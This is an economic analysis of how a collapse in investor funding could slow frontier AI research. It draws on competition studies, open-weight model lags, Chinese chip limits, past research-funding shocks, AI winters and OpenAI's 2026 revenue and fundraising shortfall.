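Studies of single industries are more useful for judging how many competitors are enough. Igami and Uetake studied hard disk makers from 1996 to 2016, a period in which mergers left only three global companies. Griffith and Van Reenen report that the study's estimates suggest innovation rises when an industry goes from one company to two and from two to three, with no clear gain after that. By contrast, Goettler and Gordon estimated that Intel would have innovated about 4% more in computer processors without its competitor AMD. But people keep a processor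 for years, so Intel had to improve its chips to persuade them to buy another. Labs charge for every token, so a monopolist lab would have much less of this incentive to keep innovating.

Five American companies run frontier labs, and Moonshot is close behind the leaders. Losing one weak lab would still leave more than three competitors, so it probably wouldn't reduce the others' incentives much, though it could change how much they spend on safety. If Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle bought the lab and kept it running, the number of competitors wouldn't fall, and the lab would have a much richer owner.

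### Whether Alphabet, Meta or governments would keep paying

If investors abandoned independent labs, Alphabet would be in the best position to keep advancing frontier AI, because it has large advertising profits, its own chips and a model close to the best. Epoch AI notes that Google's chips serve DeepMind, other internal projects and outside cloud customers. Google could therefore give DeepMind more of them if cloud demand fell. Meta could also fund research from advertising, although it rents some of its computing power from other companies.

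Both could probably keep paying for the roughly 5 gigawatts that a lab with $100 billion in revenue can afford, which would sustain research but not its recent rate of growth.

It's less clear that they would want to. If customers stopped paying for AI, Alphabet's shareholders would object to spending more on it. And if OpenAI and Anthropic both collapsed, Google would face much less pressure to replace products that already make money.

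Governments could replace some of the funding, but companies spend nearly $1 trillion a year on AI data centres and equipment, according to Epoch AI, and replacing a quarter of that would cost a government about $250 billion a year. Military contracts are more likely. The Pentagon awarded contracts to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, and Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) predicts that labs would seek more of this work after a crash. These contracts could keep a lab open, but they would mainly fund tools the military can use, and only indirectly fund better general models.

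### How far behind open-weight models are

Alternatively, developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, might take over. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of benchmarks.

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, but the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Raschka points out that labs may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

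Other measures give longer lags. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the lag averaged four months in the first part of 2026. On cybersecurity tasks, it was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A joint British and American test in July found an especially large gap in the ability to carry out cyberattacks. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the best American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

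Open-weight models also tend to do worse on tests their developers haven't seen. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison using 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Three months therefore probably underestimates the lag in general ability.

If open-weight developers could keep up their current speed without help from the leading labs, a shock to those labs could delay progress by no more than the open-weight developers' lag. Suppose the leaders slowed to half speed while an open-weight lab three months behind carried on as before. After six months, the leaders would have made three months' worth of progress at the old speed, and the open-weight lab would have caught up. It would then advance the frontier at the old speed, so progress would never be more than three months late, or eight months if the lab had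 started eight months behind.

### Whether a crash would favour China

Chatham House argues that China could benefit from an AI crash. American labs would cut staff, raise prices and focus on wealthy customers and military contracts. Chinese developers have state investment and subsidies as well as private money, and many of them make smaller, cheaper models. They could win customers in developing countries, where Chinese AI might become the standard and be hard to replace.

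The article, published in December 2025, claimed that language models were reaching a plateau, but they have since improved faster than before. The rest of its argument doesn't depend on a plateau, because high interest rates or weak sales could also cause a crash. But the argument is mainly about who would sell the most AI, and a company can sell a lot of cheap models without building the best ones.

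Chinese labs would struggle to take the lead because they have learned a great deal from American models, partly through distillation, which means training a model on a more capable model's answers. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the computing power a lab needs by several times, though probably not by ten. It also doubts that a lab with a tenth of its rivals' computing power would discover better methods faster than they do. A lab can copy an invention quickly, but it still has to train a model afterwards, which might take three months.

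American labs have recently made distillation harder. Zhipu AI (Z.AI) missed its planned November release of a large new model partly for this reason, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). 佘 disagrees that Chinese progress depends on copying, and points out that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved after the defences were in place. Moonshot credits its earlier K3 to original work on the model's architecture. These are good reasons to think Chinese labs can make progress on their own, but K3.1 Pro, released in October, could still have benefited from data Moonshot collected earlier.

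Chips are a more serious limit. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for large amounts of advanced computing power that overseas data centres provide to Chinese companies. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses this access completely, The Business Times reported. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. China's own chips can't yet replace this computing power. Huawei's data centre in Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest in the world, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

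A crash in the United States would help Chinese labs close the gap in computing power, but catching up could still take years. Suppose American labs start with ten times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals. If the American labs doubled theirs every year and the Chinese labs tripled theirs, the Chinese labs would need almost six years to catch up. If the American labs stopped adding computing power, the Chinese labs would need about two years.

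Chinese labs also need money, and how much they get would depend on the cause of the crash. Moonshot and its Chinese rivals would gain revenue if customers wanted cheaper AI, but they would lose sales if customers everywhere decided that AI wasn't useful enough to pay for. Stanford HAI, an AI research institute, considers the long-term commercial prospects of Chinese open-weight developers uncertain. With state support, they could outlast an American lab without a rich owner, but they would still need many more chips to advance the frontier at its present speed.

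## How quickly funding shocks have changed research in other fields

The delay estimates so far rest on theories about how AI progress responds to computing power. Economists have also measured what happened when companies, start-ups and university scientists lost research money. Funding often falls because a field has become less promising, so the best studies compare researchers who had similar opportunities but whose funding differed by chance.

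### Young technology companies after the dot-com crash

Share prices of American technology companies soared in the late 1990s and began to collapse in 2000. *Public Entrants, Public Equity Finance and Creative Destruction in the High-Tech Sector* (Brown and Petersen, 2007) covers six industries, including drugs, computers and electronic components. It compares companies that had gone public since 1970 with large companies that were established by then.

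The newer companies paid for much of their research by selling shares, because lenders usually want assets they can seize if a borrower fails, and research produces few of these. The older companies could use their profits. When the market for new shares boomed and then collapsed, research spending at the newer companies rose and fell with it, while spending at the older companies changed little. If disappointing technology had been the only reason for the cuts, the older companies should have cut back too. The comparison isn't perfect, because investors may have put the most money into newer companies with especially overrated ideas.

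These cuts affected a large share of all research. By 2000 the newer companies did more than half of the research in five of the industries. *Financing innovation and growth* (Brown, Fazzari and Petersen, 2009) estimated that changes in the supply of finance could explain most of the 1990s boom in American research spending. Cash flow and share sales significantly affected research at young companies but not at mature ones.

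Companies' savings softened the crash's effect on research. *Cash holdings and R&D smoothing* estimates that young companies used their cash to reduce the swings in their research spending by about 75% between 1998 and 2002. At that rate, a company that would otherwise have cut research by 40% would have cut it by about 10%. Companies do this because stopping and restarting research is expensive. If they dismiss a team, they lose its knowledge and have to recruit and train replacements later.

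Anthropic resembles the newer companies because it has relied on investors, while Google DeepMind resembles the older ones because its parent is profitable. Anthropic's reserves should let it keep research steady through a short shock. But a lab has less reason to protect rented chips than staff, because it can rent similar chips later without losing any knowledge. A lab could therefore use its savings to keep its researchers and let short-term computing contracts lapse.

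### Venture capital in recessions

Venture capital firms invest in young companies that are too risky for banks. In *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?*, Howell, Lerner and colleagues (2020) matched records of these investments to 2.68 million American patents issued from 1976 to 2017. They counted how often later patents cited each patent, a rough measure of its importance.

In recessions, early-stage start-ups received about 30% fewer investments and 39% less money, while the number of investments in later-stage companies hardly changed. Early-stage funding can also fall quickly. In the four months after March 4, 2020, as COVID-19 spread, there were 34% fewer early-stage deals per week than in the five months before.

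In recessions, the share of all patents produced by start-ups with venture capital also fell by 5.6%, from about 3.6% to 3.4%. The quality of their patents fell more. Their patents were 2.5 times as likely as other patents to be among the most cited 1% in normal times, but only twice as likely in recessions. The decline came entirely from early-stage companies.

Individual companies' patents didn't get worse in recessions, so Howell and colleagues think investors chose to fund less innovative companies. Companies that patented for the first time in a recession could also have produced weaker patents. Investors had existing companies to rescue and expected trouble raising more money themselves, so they favoured companies closer to making a profit.

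Two findings suggest that the supply of money mattered as well as the quality of opportunities. First, early-stage investment fell by similar proportions in most industries, even though a recession should hurt demand for consumer goods much more than demand for new drugs. Second, start-ups that had raised money in the six months before a recession kept producing important patents during it. They faced the same economy as other start-ups but had more cash.

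Another possible explanation for the second finding is that investors pick more innovative companies just before a recession. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, found that start-ups first funded in booms were more likely to go bankrupt, but that those which reached the stock market had higher valuations and more patents. Under this explanation, the supply of money would still matter, but through investors' choices rather than through companies running out of cash.

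Howell and colleagues also cite a 2015 study by Townsend with a cleaner comparison. After the dot-com crash, venture capital firms that had invested heavily in information technology were more likely to stop funding their companies in other fields, such as biotechnology. The biotechnology companies lost funding because their investors had made bad internet investments, although the companies' own prospects hadn't changed.

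Frontier labs are much more like later-stage companies, so these results suggest that a recession would do more damage to new AI companies with unusual methods than to frontier labs. However, no company in the data needed funding on the scale of Anthropic's $65 billion round. An investor can rescue a $50 million start-up out of existing funds, but very few could do that for a frontier lab.

### Why investors avoid risky research when money is scarce

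Investors usually fund a risky project in stages so they can stop if the first results are bad. Suppose a start-up needs $10 million for an experiment that has a one in five chance of working. If it works, the company needs another $40 million to build a product worth $140 million. The expected profit is 0.2 × ($140 million − $40 million) − $10 million = $10 million, so the project is worth funding.

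Now suppose investors think there is only a 40% chance that anyone will make the second payment. The expected profit becomes 0.2 × 0.4 × $100 million − $10 million, or a loss of $2 million. Nobody wants to make the first payment, even though the idea is as good as before.

The investor could guarantee the money by paying all $50 million at the start. But if the company spent it whatever the experiment showed, the expected loss would be $22 million ($50 million − 0.2 × $140 million). Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf call this problem financing risk, and argue that it harms the most innovative companies most, because being able to stop early is worth most when results are very uncertain. A company that can become profitable on its first payment avoids the problem.

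AI labs are exposed to financing risk because each generation of models needs a larger investment than the last. An investor considering a new data centre in 2027 has to guess whether other investors will pay for the next one. So investment could fall as soon as investors expect money to become scarce, even if they all still have plenty.

### When a university lab's grant arrives late

Studies of university science use much more detailed spending records. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, gives independent labs a standard grant that lasts four or five years, and the labs then have to apply for a renewal. *Science, interrupted* (Tham, 2023) compared labs whose renewals arrived more than 30 days late with labs whose renewals arrived on time.

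Labs that depended on a single grant began to spend less than the comparison group about three months before the old grant expired. In the worst month they spent 96% less, and they didn't catch up until nine months after the expiry date. Over the 16 months from the start of the decline, they spent 52% less. The decline may have started early partly because labs that already knew their renewal was coming spent more.

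Labs with several grants kept their total spending steady, because they could pay for the interrupted work with other money. A frontier AI lab with several investors and many customers has similar protection if one of them leaves, but not if the whole industry loses funding at once.

Tham's estimates were too imprecise to show whether the interruptions reduced the number of papers. The NIH may also have renewed what it saw as the best projects first, which would make the late ones look less productive for reasons unrelated to the delay. The spending figures are more convincing, but a university lab has far smaller reserves than Anthropic. A frontier lab probably wouldn't cut its spending by 96% because a payment came a few months late.

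### When a whole field loses funding

In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues followed about 18,000 people at 22 American universities from 2001 to 2017. They found 61 cases in which funding for a government research programme, such as the one for cardiovascular disease, fell by at least 40% in one year. They then compared changes in the work of about 1,300 affected people with changes over the same years in the work of 16,700 people in unaffected programmes.

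Babina and colleagues think the cuts mostly came from politics, as when Congress reserved part of an agency's budget for something else. A lack of good ideas in the fields probably wasn't the cause, since funding hadn't been declining beforehand and returned to its old level in less than three years. Private companies working on the same technologies also showed no immediate change.

Although the programmes recovered, the affected researchers' own federal funding fell by about 28% and stayed low. Private companies replaced some of the money, so the researchers' total funding fell by only 14%. The number of papers they published fell by about 15%, starting in the second or third year after the cut. The year-by-year figures are noisy, but the decline is clearer for papers in leading journals, where it began in the second year.

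Papers fell by 15% after funding fell by 14%, which looks roughly proportional, but the kind of research also changed. Papers on basic science fell by 26%. Researchers became about twice as likely to obtain a patent in a given year, though the extra patents received few citations and more of them belonged to private companies. Researchers' annual chance of starting a high-tech company fell by about 80%, from 0.23% to roughly 0.05%.

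Babina and colleagues attribute most of this to the switch to private money. Federal grants usually leave researchers free to publish their results or use them in a start-up, while companies often demand the rights to what they fund. If a frontier lab replaced investors' money with a large customer's, it could likewise keep total spending up while its research moved towards what that customer wants.

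### Why staff losses last longer than cuts

A government can restore a programme's budget in one year, but the people who left have often found other work by then. In Babina and colleagues' data, affected people were about 30% less likely to work at a university after the cut. Graduate students and early-career researchers are especially exposed because many have no permanent job and are paid from grants.

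The time it takes to train scientists makes the gap last longer. If a university halves its doctoral intake for two years, and a doctorate takes six, it will graduate half as many new scientists in two later years, even if its funding has fully recovered. Some of the missing scientists would also have trained students of their own.

The longest-running example is the American military's withdrawal from university research. Until 1970 the Department of Defense was the most important funder of university physics and engineering. By the mid-1970s its funding had fallen by nearly two-thirds, and it never fully recovered. Gross, Sampat and Zhang (2026) found in *Retreating from Science* that universities later had fewer scientists, produced fewer PhDs and published less research. Early-career scientists with military funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and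 many went to industry.

At first, this movement of scientists seemed to help industry. In the areas most exposed to the cuts, defence patents that drew on science increased, then went into a long decline. Companies could hire the scientists that universities had already trained, but fewer new scientists came after them. Because the funding never recovered, we can't tell from this case how much of the damage a temporary cut would have done.

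AI labs can rebuild faster than universities because they mostly hire trained people. But if every lab is cutting jobs, some researchers will move to finance or other software work, and high salaries may not bring them all back.

### The American science cuts of 2025

In early 2025 the American government cancelled or froze nearly $3 billion of NIH and National Science Foundation grants, affecting about 3,800 projects, according to *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026). Oliveira et al. (2026) count 2,291 cancelled NIH grants, worth $2.45 billion, in *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups*. Courts and agencies later reinstated some grants.

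Universities reacted within weeks to the 2025 disruptions in US federal science funding. The University of Pennsylvania froze hiring on March 10, and the University of California had done the same by March 19, according to *Early career researcher responses to 2025 United States federal science funding disruptions*. By September, 53 universities had announced hiring freezes, redundancies or cuts to doctoral admissions because of lost federal money (*Science under Threat?*, 2026). Many were responding to expected cuts as well as to money already lost.

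Much of the damage did not show up in total spending. The NIH spent nearly its usual amount by the end of the financial year, but it funded about 3,500 fewer grants than in an average year of the previous decade. One reason was a new rule requiring it to pay for some grants in full at the start. If a grant costs $500,000 a year for four years, $100 million pays for the first year of 200 grants but for all four years of only 50.

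*Critical Shortfall in NIH Support for Medical Physics Research* found that total NIH funding for members of the American medical physicists' association was about the same in 2025 as in 2024, but new awards and competitive renewals fell by 51%. Extensions of existing projects made up the difference. Long computing contracts could similarly keep a frontier lab's total spending steady while leaving less money for new work.

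Universities' research spending has since fallen too. At the University of Wisconsin–Madison, new awards fell by 30% in 2025 and federal research funding by 17%, according to the Wisconsin Alumni Association's *UW–Madison Federal Research Funding Update Fall 2026* (2026). The Association of American Universities (AAU) reports that MIT's federally funded campus research activity has dropped by more than 20% in a year. New NIH awards also got off to a slow start in the 2026 financial year and were 66% below the 2021–2024 level by the end of February, even though Congress had provided the money (AAU's *What is “Slow Spending?”*).

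The effect on careers is less certain. Azoulay and colleagues surveyed 916 doctoral students and early-career researchers in biomedicine shortly after the changes began. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academic research, 22 percentage points fewer than recalled feeling that way six months earlier. These answers describe intentions, and respondents may have misremembered how they felt before the crisis. If the pattern Babina and colleagues found holds, the main fall in papers would begin in 2027 or 2028.

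### Railways and fibre-optic cable

Investment booms can leave infrastructure that stays useful after investors lose their money. British railway shares rose sharply in the early 1840s, peaked in 1845 and lost about two-thirds of their value by 1850. But construction spending kept rising until 1847. Investors had typically paid only a small part of the share price at first, and the railway companies could demand the rest as building went on, so many investors had to keep paying for lines they no longer believed in.

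Companies never built about a third of the railways that Parliament had approved. Even so, the network grew from roughly 2,000 miles in the mid-1840s to about 6,000 in 1850, and passenger journeys roughly doubled between 1845 and 1850. AI labs' compute commitments could likewise keep data centres opening after investors lose confidence. But a lab can go bankrupt and stop paying, whereas railway companies could pursue thousands of separate shareholders for payment.

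The telecom boom of the late 1990s ended with a much larger surplus. *Economic Repercussions of the Stock Market Bubble* explains that rising share prices make it easier for companies to sell new shares and pay for equipment. Telecom companies used the money they raised to lay fibre-optic cable across the United States and under the oceans. They put many spare fibres in each trench because digging was the expensive part. Engineers also found ways to send far more data through each fibre, which added to the surplus.

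Technology shares began to fall in March 2000. American telecom companies' spending on equipment fell from 2001 and had dropped by more than half by 2003. Companies were using only a small percentage of the fibre in the ground, and wholesale prices on some busy routes fell by around 90%. Global Crossing, which owned an international cable network, listed assets of $22.4 billion when it filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. A Singaporean company bought 61.5% of the reorganised business for $250 million the following year.

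The cables kept working under their new owners, and cheap capacity helped later internet companies such as YouTube, which launched in 2005, and Netflix, which began streaming in 2007. The people who designed the equipment fared much worse. Nortel, a Canadian company that made equipment for fibre-optic networks, cut roughly two-thirds of its staff between 2000 and 2003. With so much surplus capacity, suppliers had little reason to develop the next generation of equipment.

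AI chips would lose their value much faster than unused fibre. Chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, a dollar would buy about 3.7 times as much computing power after five years, and surplus chips left unused that long would be badly out of date. An AI glut would therefore help researchers most in its first year or two, when chips were cheap to rent and still competitive. The buildings and power connections would last much longer and could be used for newer chips.

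### How long the effects took

The table collects these delays. A dash means that nothing above measures the effect.

| Funding shock | Spending | Staff | Patents or papers | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot-com crash, young companies | Research spending falls with share sales | – | – | – |
| Recessions, early-stage start-ups | Deals fall within four months (2020) | – | Patents fall in number and quality during the recession | – |
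| Late grant renewals | Falls from three months before expiry, recovers nine months after | Pay falls along with other spending | No clear effect | – |
| One-year cuts to narrow fields | Researchers' federal funding falls soon afterwards and stays low | More people leave universities | Papers fall from year two or three, patents rise from year two | Fewer new high-tech companies, with the gap growing over five years |
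| Military cuts of the 1970s | Falls by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s | Long decline in university scientists and new PhDs | Defence patents rise, then decline in the long run | – |
| US science cuts of 2025 | New grants fall within months | Hiring freezes by March 2025 | Main effect likely from 2027 | – |
| British railway crash | Construction peaks two years after share prices | – | – | New lines still opening five years after the peak |
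| Telecom crash | Falls from the year after share prices peak | Large job cuts from 2001 | – | Online video uses the cheap capacity five to seven years later |

Research output usually falls later than spending because researchers are still finishing work that earlier money paid for. Suppose a group starts four projects a year and each takes two years. If it starts only two projects in 2027, it will still finish four that year and four in 2028, then two in 2029. Only about a third of NIH grants produce at least half of their papers within the first two years, according to *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact of US Federal Research Funding* (2026).

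Funding shocks affect start-ups' patents much sooner than university papers. Howell and colleagues cite earlier evidence that companies' patent applications depend mostly on research spending in the same year. Investors can also take only weeks to change which companies they fund. A university scientist, however, may have two years left on a grant when the cuts come, and Babina and colleagues found that researchers who had recently won a grant were largely unaffected.

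### What is different about labs that rent computing power

If investors pulled back from a frontier lab, most of the lag between the loss of funding and slower research would probably come before research spending fell. Contracts and unfinished data centres could keep the lab's computing power growing for a year or more. Once it ran short of chips, the effect on its models could appear within months, because a large training run takes weeks or months and labs release models frequently. A lab might therefore lose little for two years and then slow down quickly, whereas a university can lose staff within weeks and keep publishing for two years. Labs with contracts they can cancel at 90 days' notice could slow down much sooner.

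A lab could also recover its computing power more easily than a university recovers its scientists, as long as suppliers had kept building data centres.

None of these studies gives a reliable estimate of the effect of a shock that hits every frontier lab at once. Most compare people or companies that lost funding with others that didn't, so they leave out any effects the two groups shared. The affected researchers could also turn to other funders, such as the private companies in Babina and colleagues' study. If all labs lost their investors at once, they would have fewer alternatives, and the damage could be larger than these studies suggest.

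A funding shock to the whole industry would also make research cheaper, unlike a shock to one small group. If every lab spent 25% less and chip rents fell by 25%, a lab that rented all its chips at market prices could keep the same amount of computing power. A lab with long contracts would benefit much less.

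## What happened when AI developers ran short of money

AI research lost much of its funding in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, periods known as AI winters. In 2023 and 2024 several start-ups could no longer afford frontier training, and in late 2026 OpenAI fell behind its revenue and fundraising targets. There are only a few such cases, and in most of them the technology had also disappointed people, so it's hard to separate the effect of the funding shortage.

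### The cuts of the 1970s

Governments paid for most early AI research, and machine translation was the first part of it they came to doubt. In 1966 a committee advising American agencies reported that computers translated more slowly, less accurately and at greater cost than people did. The agencies had spent about $20 million on this research, and most of them soon stopped funding it. The work that survived had narrower aims. From 1970 the US Air Force used a program called Systran to get the gist of Russian documents, and a Canadian program began translating weather forecasts later in the decade.

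Britain's cuts followed a review by the mathematician James Lighthill, which the Science Research Council published in 1973. Lighthill approved of automation for particular industrial jobs and of computer models of the brain, but saw little value in general-purpose robots. One of his main objections was that the number of possible plans grows too fast for a computer to search as plans get longer. A robot that chooses among ten actions at each step has 100,000 possible five-step plans and 10 billion ten-step plans.

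The council then sharply reduced its support for AI, and robotics suffered most. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh had built Freddy, a robot that could sort through a heap of parts and assemble a toy car. Work on it ended in 1976. Logic programming, in which a computer draws conclusions from stated facts and rules, needed only a computer and a few researchers, and it continued at Edinburgh. Japan built a national computing project around it in 1982. This alarmed the British government, which launched a £350 million computing programme the following year. AI was one of its main subjects, so large-scale funding returned to British AI research after about ten years.

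In the United States, a 1969 law limited the Defense Department to funding research with a clear military use. The department's research agency, DARPA, spent about $15 million on speech recognition between 1971 and 1976. By 1976, a system at Carnegie Mellon University could handle about 1,000 words and met most of the programme's goals, but DARPA didn't pay for a follow-up. IBM had its own speech group, which hired some of the Carnegie Mellon researchers and developed the statistical methods that later became standard. When DARPA resumed funding speech recognition in the mid-1980s, it could build on work that IBM had paid for.

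The historian Thomas Haigh has argued that there was no first AI winter, because the field kept growing during the 1970s. The cuts did end particular projects, and they set British robotics back by years. But Lighthill was right that search was a serious obstacle, so some of these projects would probably have slowed even without the cuts.

### The end of the Lisp machine market

In the 1980s, companies spent heavily on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Many ran on Lisp machines, computers that cost tens of thousands of dollars each and were designed for Lisp, the programming language most AI researchers used. Around 1987, ordinary workstations that cost much less became able to run the same programs, and sales of Lisp machines collapsed. One maker, LMI, went bankrupt that year. Its larger rival Symbolics shrank for several years and filed for bankruptcy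 in 1993.

The immediate cause of this collapse helped AI researchers, who could now do the same work on cheaper computers. But companies were also losing interest in expert systems, because they had to keep revising thousands of rules as their products changed, and the programs failed on cases the rules didn't cover.

Defence funding for AI also fell at about the same time. DARPA had started a large computing programme in 1983, with plans for a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and software for planning battles. In 1987 Jacob Schwartz took over the office responsible for it. He thought expert systems were overrated and cut AI funding heavily, while DARPA put more money into parallel supercomputers.

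Some of the work continued with less money or different funders. DARPA ended its main self-driving vehicle project in the late 1980s, but Carnegie Mellon kept working on the problem. In 1989 a researcher there showed that a small neural network could learn to steer a van by watching a person drive. The American military used an AI planning tool to organise transport during the Gulf War of 1991. Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs, which the telephone company AT&T owned, trained a neural network to read handwritten postcodes. A Canadian research institute helped support Geoffrey Hinton's work on neural networks in Toronto.

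Today's frontier models descend from that neural network research, which had never been the main beneficiary of the expert systems boom. The research was also very cheap: LeCun's 1989 network had fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers and took three days to train on one workstation. A small group with a sympathetic employer could therefore keep the whole line of research going. A small group could not keep frontier training going now, though it could still study new methods on small models.

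### Start-ups that gave up frontier training

Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 to develop a chatbot called Pi, and planned to build a cluster of 22,000 Nvidia chips. Nine months later Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with most of its staff of about 70. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence to use Inflection's models. Inflection still had cash, but Pi earned hardly any revenue despite having millions of users, and each new model would have cost much more than the last.

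What remained of Inflection turned to selling software to businesses. Its former staff continued training large models at Microsoft, which released its first big in-house language model in August 2025, 17 months after they arrived. A contract with OpenAI had limited the size of the models Microsoft could train, so money probably wasn't the main reason for the delay.

Adept, which was developing AI agents that operate ordinary software, raised $350 million in March 2023. In June 2024 Amazon hired its chief executive, David Luan, and much of its team, and licensed its technology. Adept said its original plan would have required it to focus on raising money for larger models. Nine months after the deal, Luan's group at Amazon released an agent that could use a web browser.

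Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, came much closer to running out of money. It had raised about $100 million in October 2022. *Forbes* reported that it expected to spend $153 million in 2023, including $99 million on computing, and to earn $11 million. Its chief executive resigned in March 2024, and it laid off about a tenth of its staff the following month. In June new investors rescued the company with about $80 million, and suppliers reportedly forgave around $100 million of its debts.

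Several of the researchers behind Stable Diffusion had left by then. They founded Black Forest Labs, raised $31 million and released an image model called FLUX.1 in August 2024. Many users preferred it to Stability's latest model, which had become notorious for drawing deformed bodies. Stability kept releasing models, but within about five months the leading work in open image generation had moved to Black Forest Labs.

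All three start-ups cut back within two years of raising a large sum. In each case other companies quickly hired the researchers, so the field lost little of their work. But Microsoft, Amazon and Black Forest Labs' investors could pay for this only because they had plenty of money while the start-ups were struggling, and that would be much rarer if a shock hit the whole industry at once.

### Why OpenAI's $70 billion became $50 billion

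OpenAI is the first leading lab to miss both its revenue and fundraising targets while its spending was growing this fast. Its accounts are private, so most of the figures come from unnamed sources quoted in the press.

OpenAI told investors in September 2026 that its annualised revenue was approaching $70 billion. In October it gave other investors a figure of almost $50 billion for September. Most of the gap came from an attempt to make OpenAI's revenue comparable with Anthropic's, according to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters report. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, describes the gap as a plummet of nearly $20 billion.

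According to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026), the $70 billion figure used Anthropic's method of counting sales through cloud companies and the $50 billion figure used OpenAI's own. The method had changed, so OpenAI hadn't lost $20 billion of sales. Its annualised revenue grew by 77% in the third quarter, according to *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026). Investors still sold AI shares on the day of the report. Oracle, which has large contracts to build data centres for OpenAI, fell 5.5%, and CoreWeave fell 8%.

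### Two months without growth

OpenAI's revenue stalled after September. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that annualised revenue was still roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about 20% below the company's target. That implies a target of about $62 billion, so OpenAI was earning around $1 billion a month less than planned.

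The newspaper's sources partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model. But OpenAI released it on November 17, so it can't explain the first seven weeks of the stall. Stronger competition fits the dates better. *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site 虎嗅, notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 19 days after OpenAI's successful GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5.5 could match Anthropic's best model on most tasks at 40% of the price. In October, Google launched Gemini 4 Argon at a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's price. OpenAI has also acknowledged that it lost ground to competitors by pausing work on its strongest model in September to do safety research.

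Fundraising was going badly too. In September OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) summarises *Financial Times* reporting that OpenAI had reduced this to about $20 billion at $1.25 trillion by the end of October, because some investors cut their commitments when AI shares fell. By November 6 OpenAI had raised only about $11 billion, and it gave investors more time. The round was still open in early December.

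### How long OpenAI's cash would last

OpenAI now expects to use $45 billion of cash in 2026, roughly 80% more than it first forecast, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). It also raised its revenue forecast for the year by about 16%, to $35 billion, according to 杨's *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (2026), so lower revenue isn't the reason for the increase.

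Adding revenue to cash use gives a rough estimate of total spending. OpenAI originally expected about $30 billion in revenue and $25 billion in cash use, which implies about $55 billion of spending. The new forecasts imply $80 billion. OpenAI increased its planned spending by almost half, mainly because of computing contracts and hardware. It then found it harder to raise money.

OpenAI still has large reserves, which Forlini's source puts at $130 billion. *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026) gives a similar figure for the end of September. For 2027, OpenAI forecasts $105 billion in revenue and $40 billion in cash use, which implies spending of $145 billion. The table shows how long $130 billion would last if OpenAI spent $145 billion every year but earned less than it expects.

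| Yearly revenue | Cash used per year | Runway |
|---|---:|---:|
| $105 billion, as forecast | $40 billion | 3.3 years |
| $84 billion, 20% below forecast | $61 billion | 2.1 years |
| $50 billion, no growth from November | $95 billion | 1.4 years |

In the last case, OpenAI would certainly cut its spending long before the cash ran out, and it would need fewer chips for customers. But even its own plans depend on outside money. In July it projected that it would use $278 billion of cash between 2026 and 2030. After this year's $45 billion, it would still need $233 billion, at least $100 billion more than it holds.

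By early November, OpenAI had raised $19 billion less than it originally wanted. This shortfall is small compared with either the target or the amount raised, and equals about five months of cash use at this year's rate. The bigger danger is that investors might also refuse to fund the larger amounts OpenAI will need later. According to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, borrowing would also be expensive because the company has no credit rating from the major agencies.

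### Most of the side projects went before the stall

OpenAI has closed or reduced several projects this year, but most of those cuts came too early to be a response to the autumn shortfall. According to Constantin's *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (2026), OpenAI shut down its video generator, Sora, in March because Sora used too much computing power. By August it had also scaled back its Atlas web browser and a partnership with Disney. 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), a summary of a *TIME* cover story, says the company moved the computing power and staff to its coding product, Codex.

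OpenAI's annualised revenue doubled from about $20 billion to $40 billion while it was making these changes. It was short of chips, and Anthropic was winning the business customers who pay the most. A lab can therefore narrow its research even when its revenue is growing quickly, if it has better uses for the computing power. It can also reverse such changes. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported in October that the company was planning to bring the video model back.

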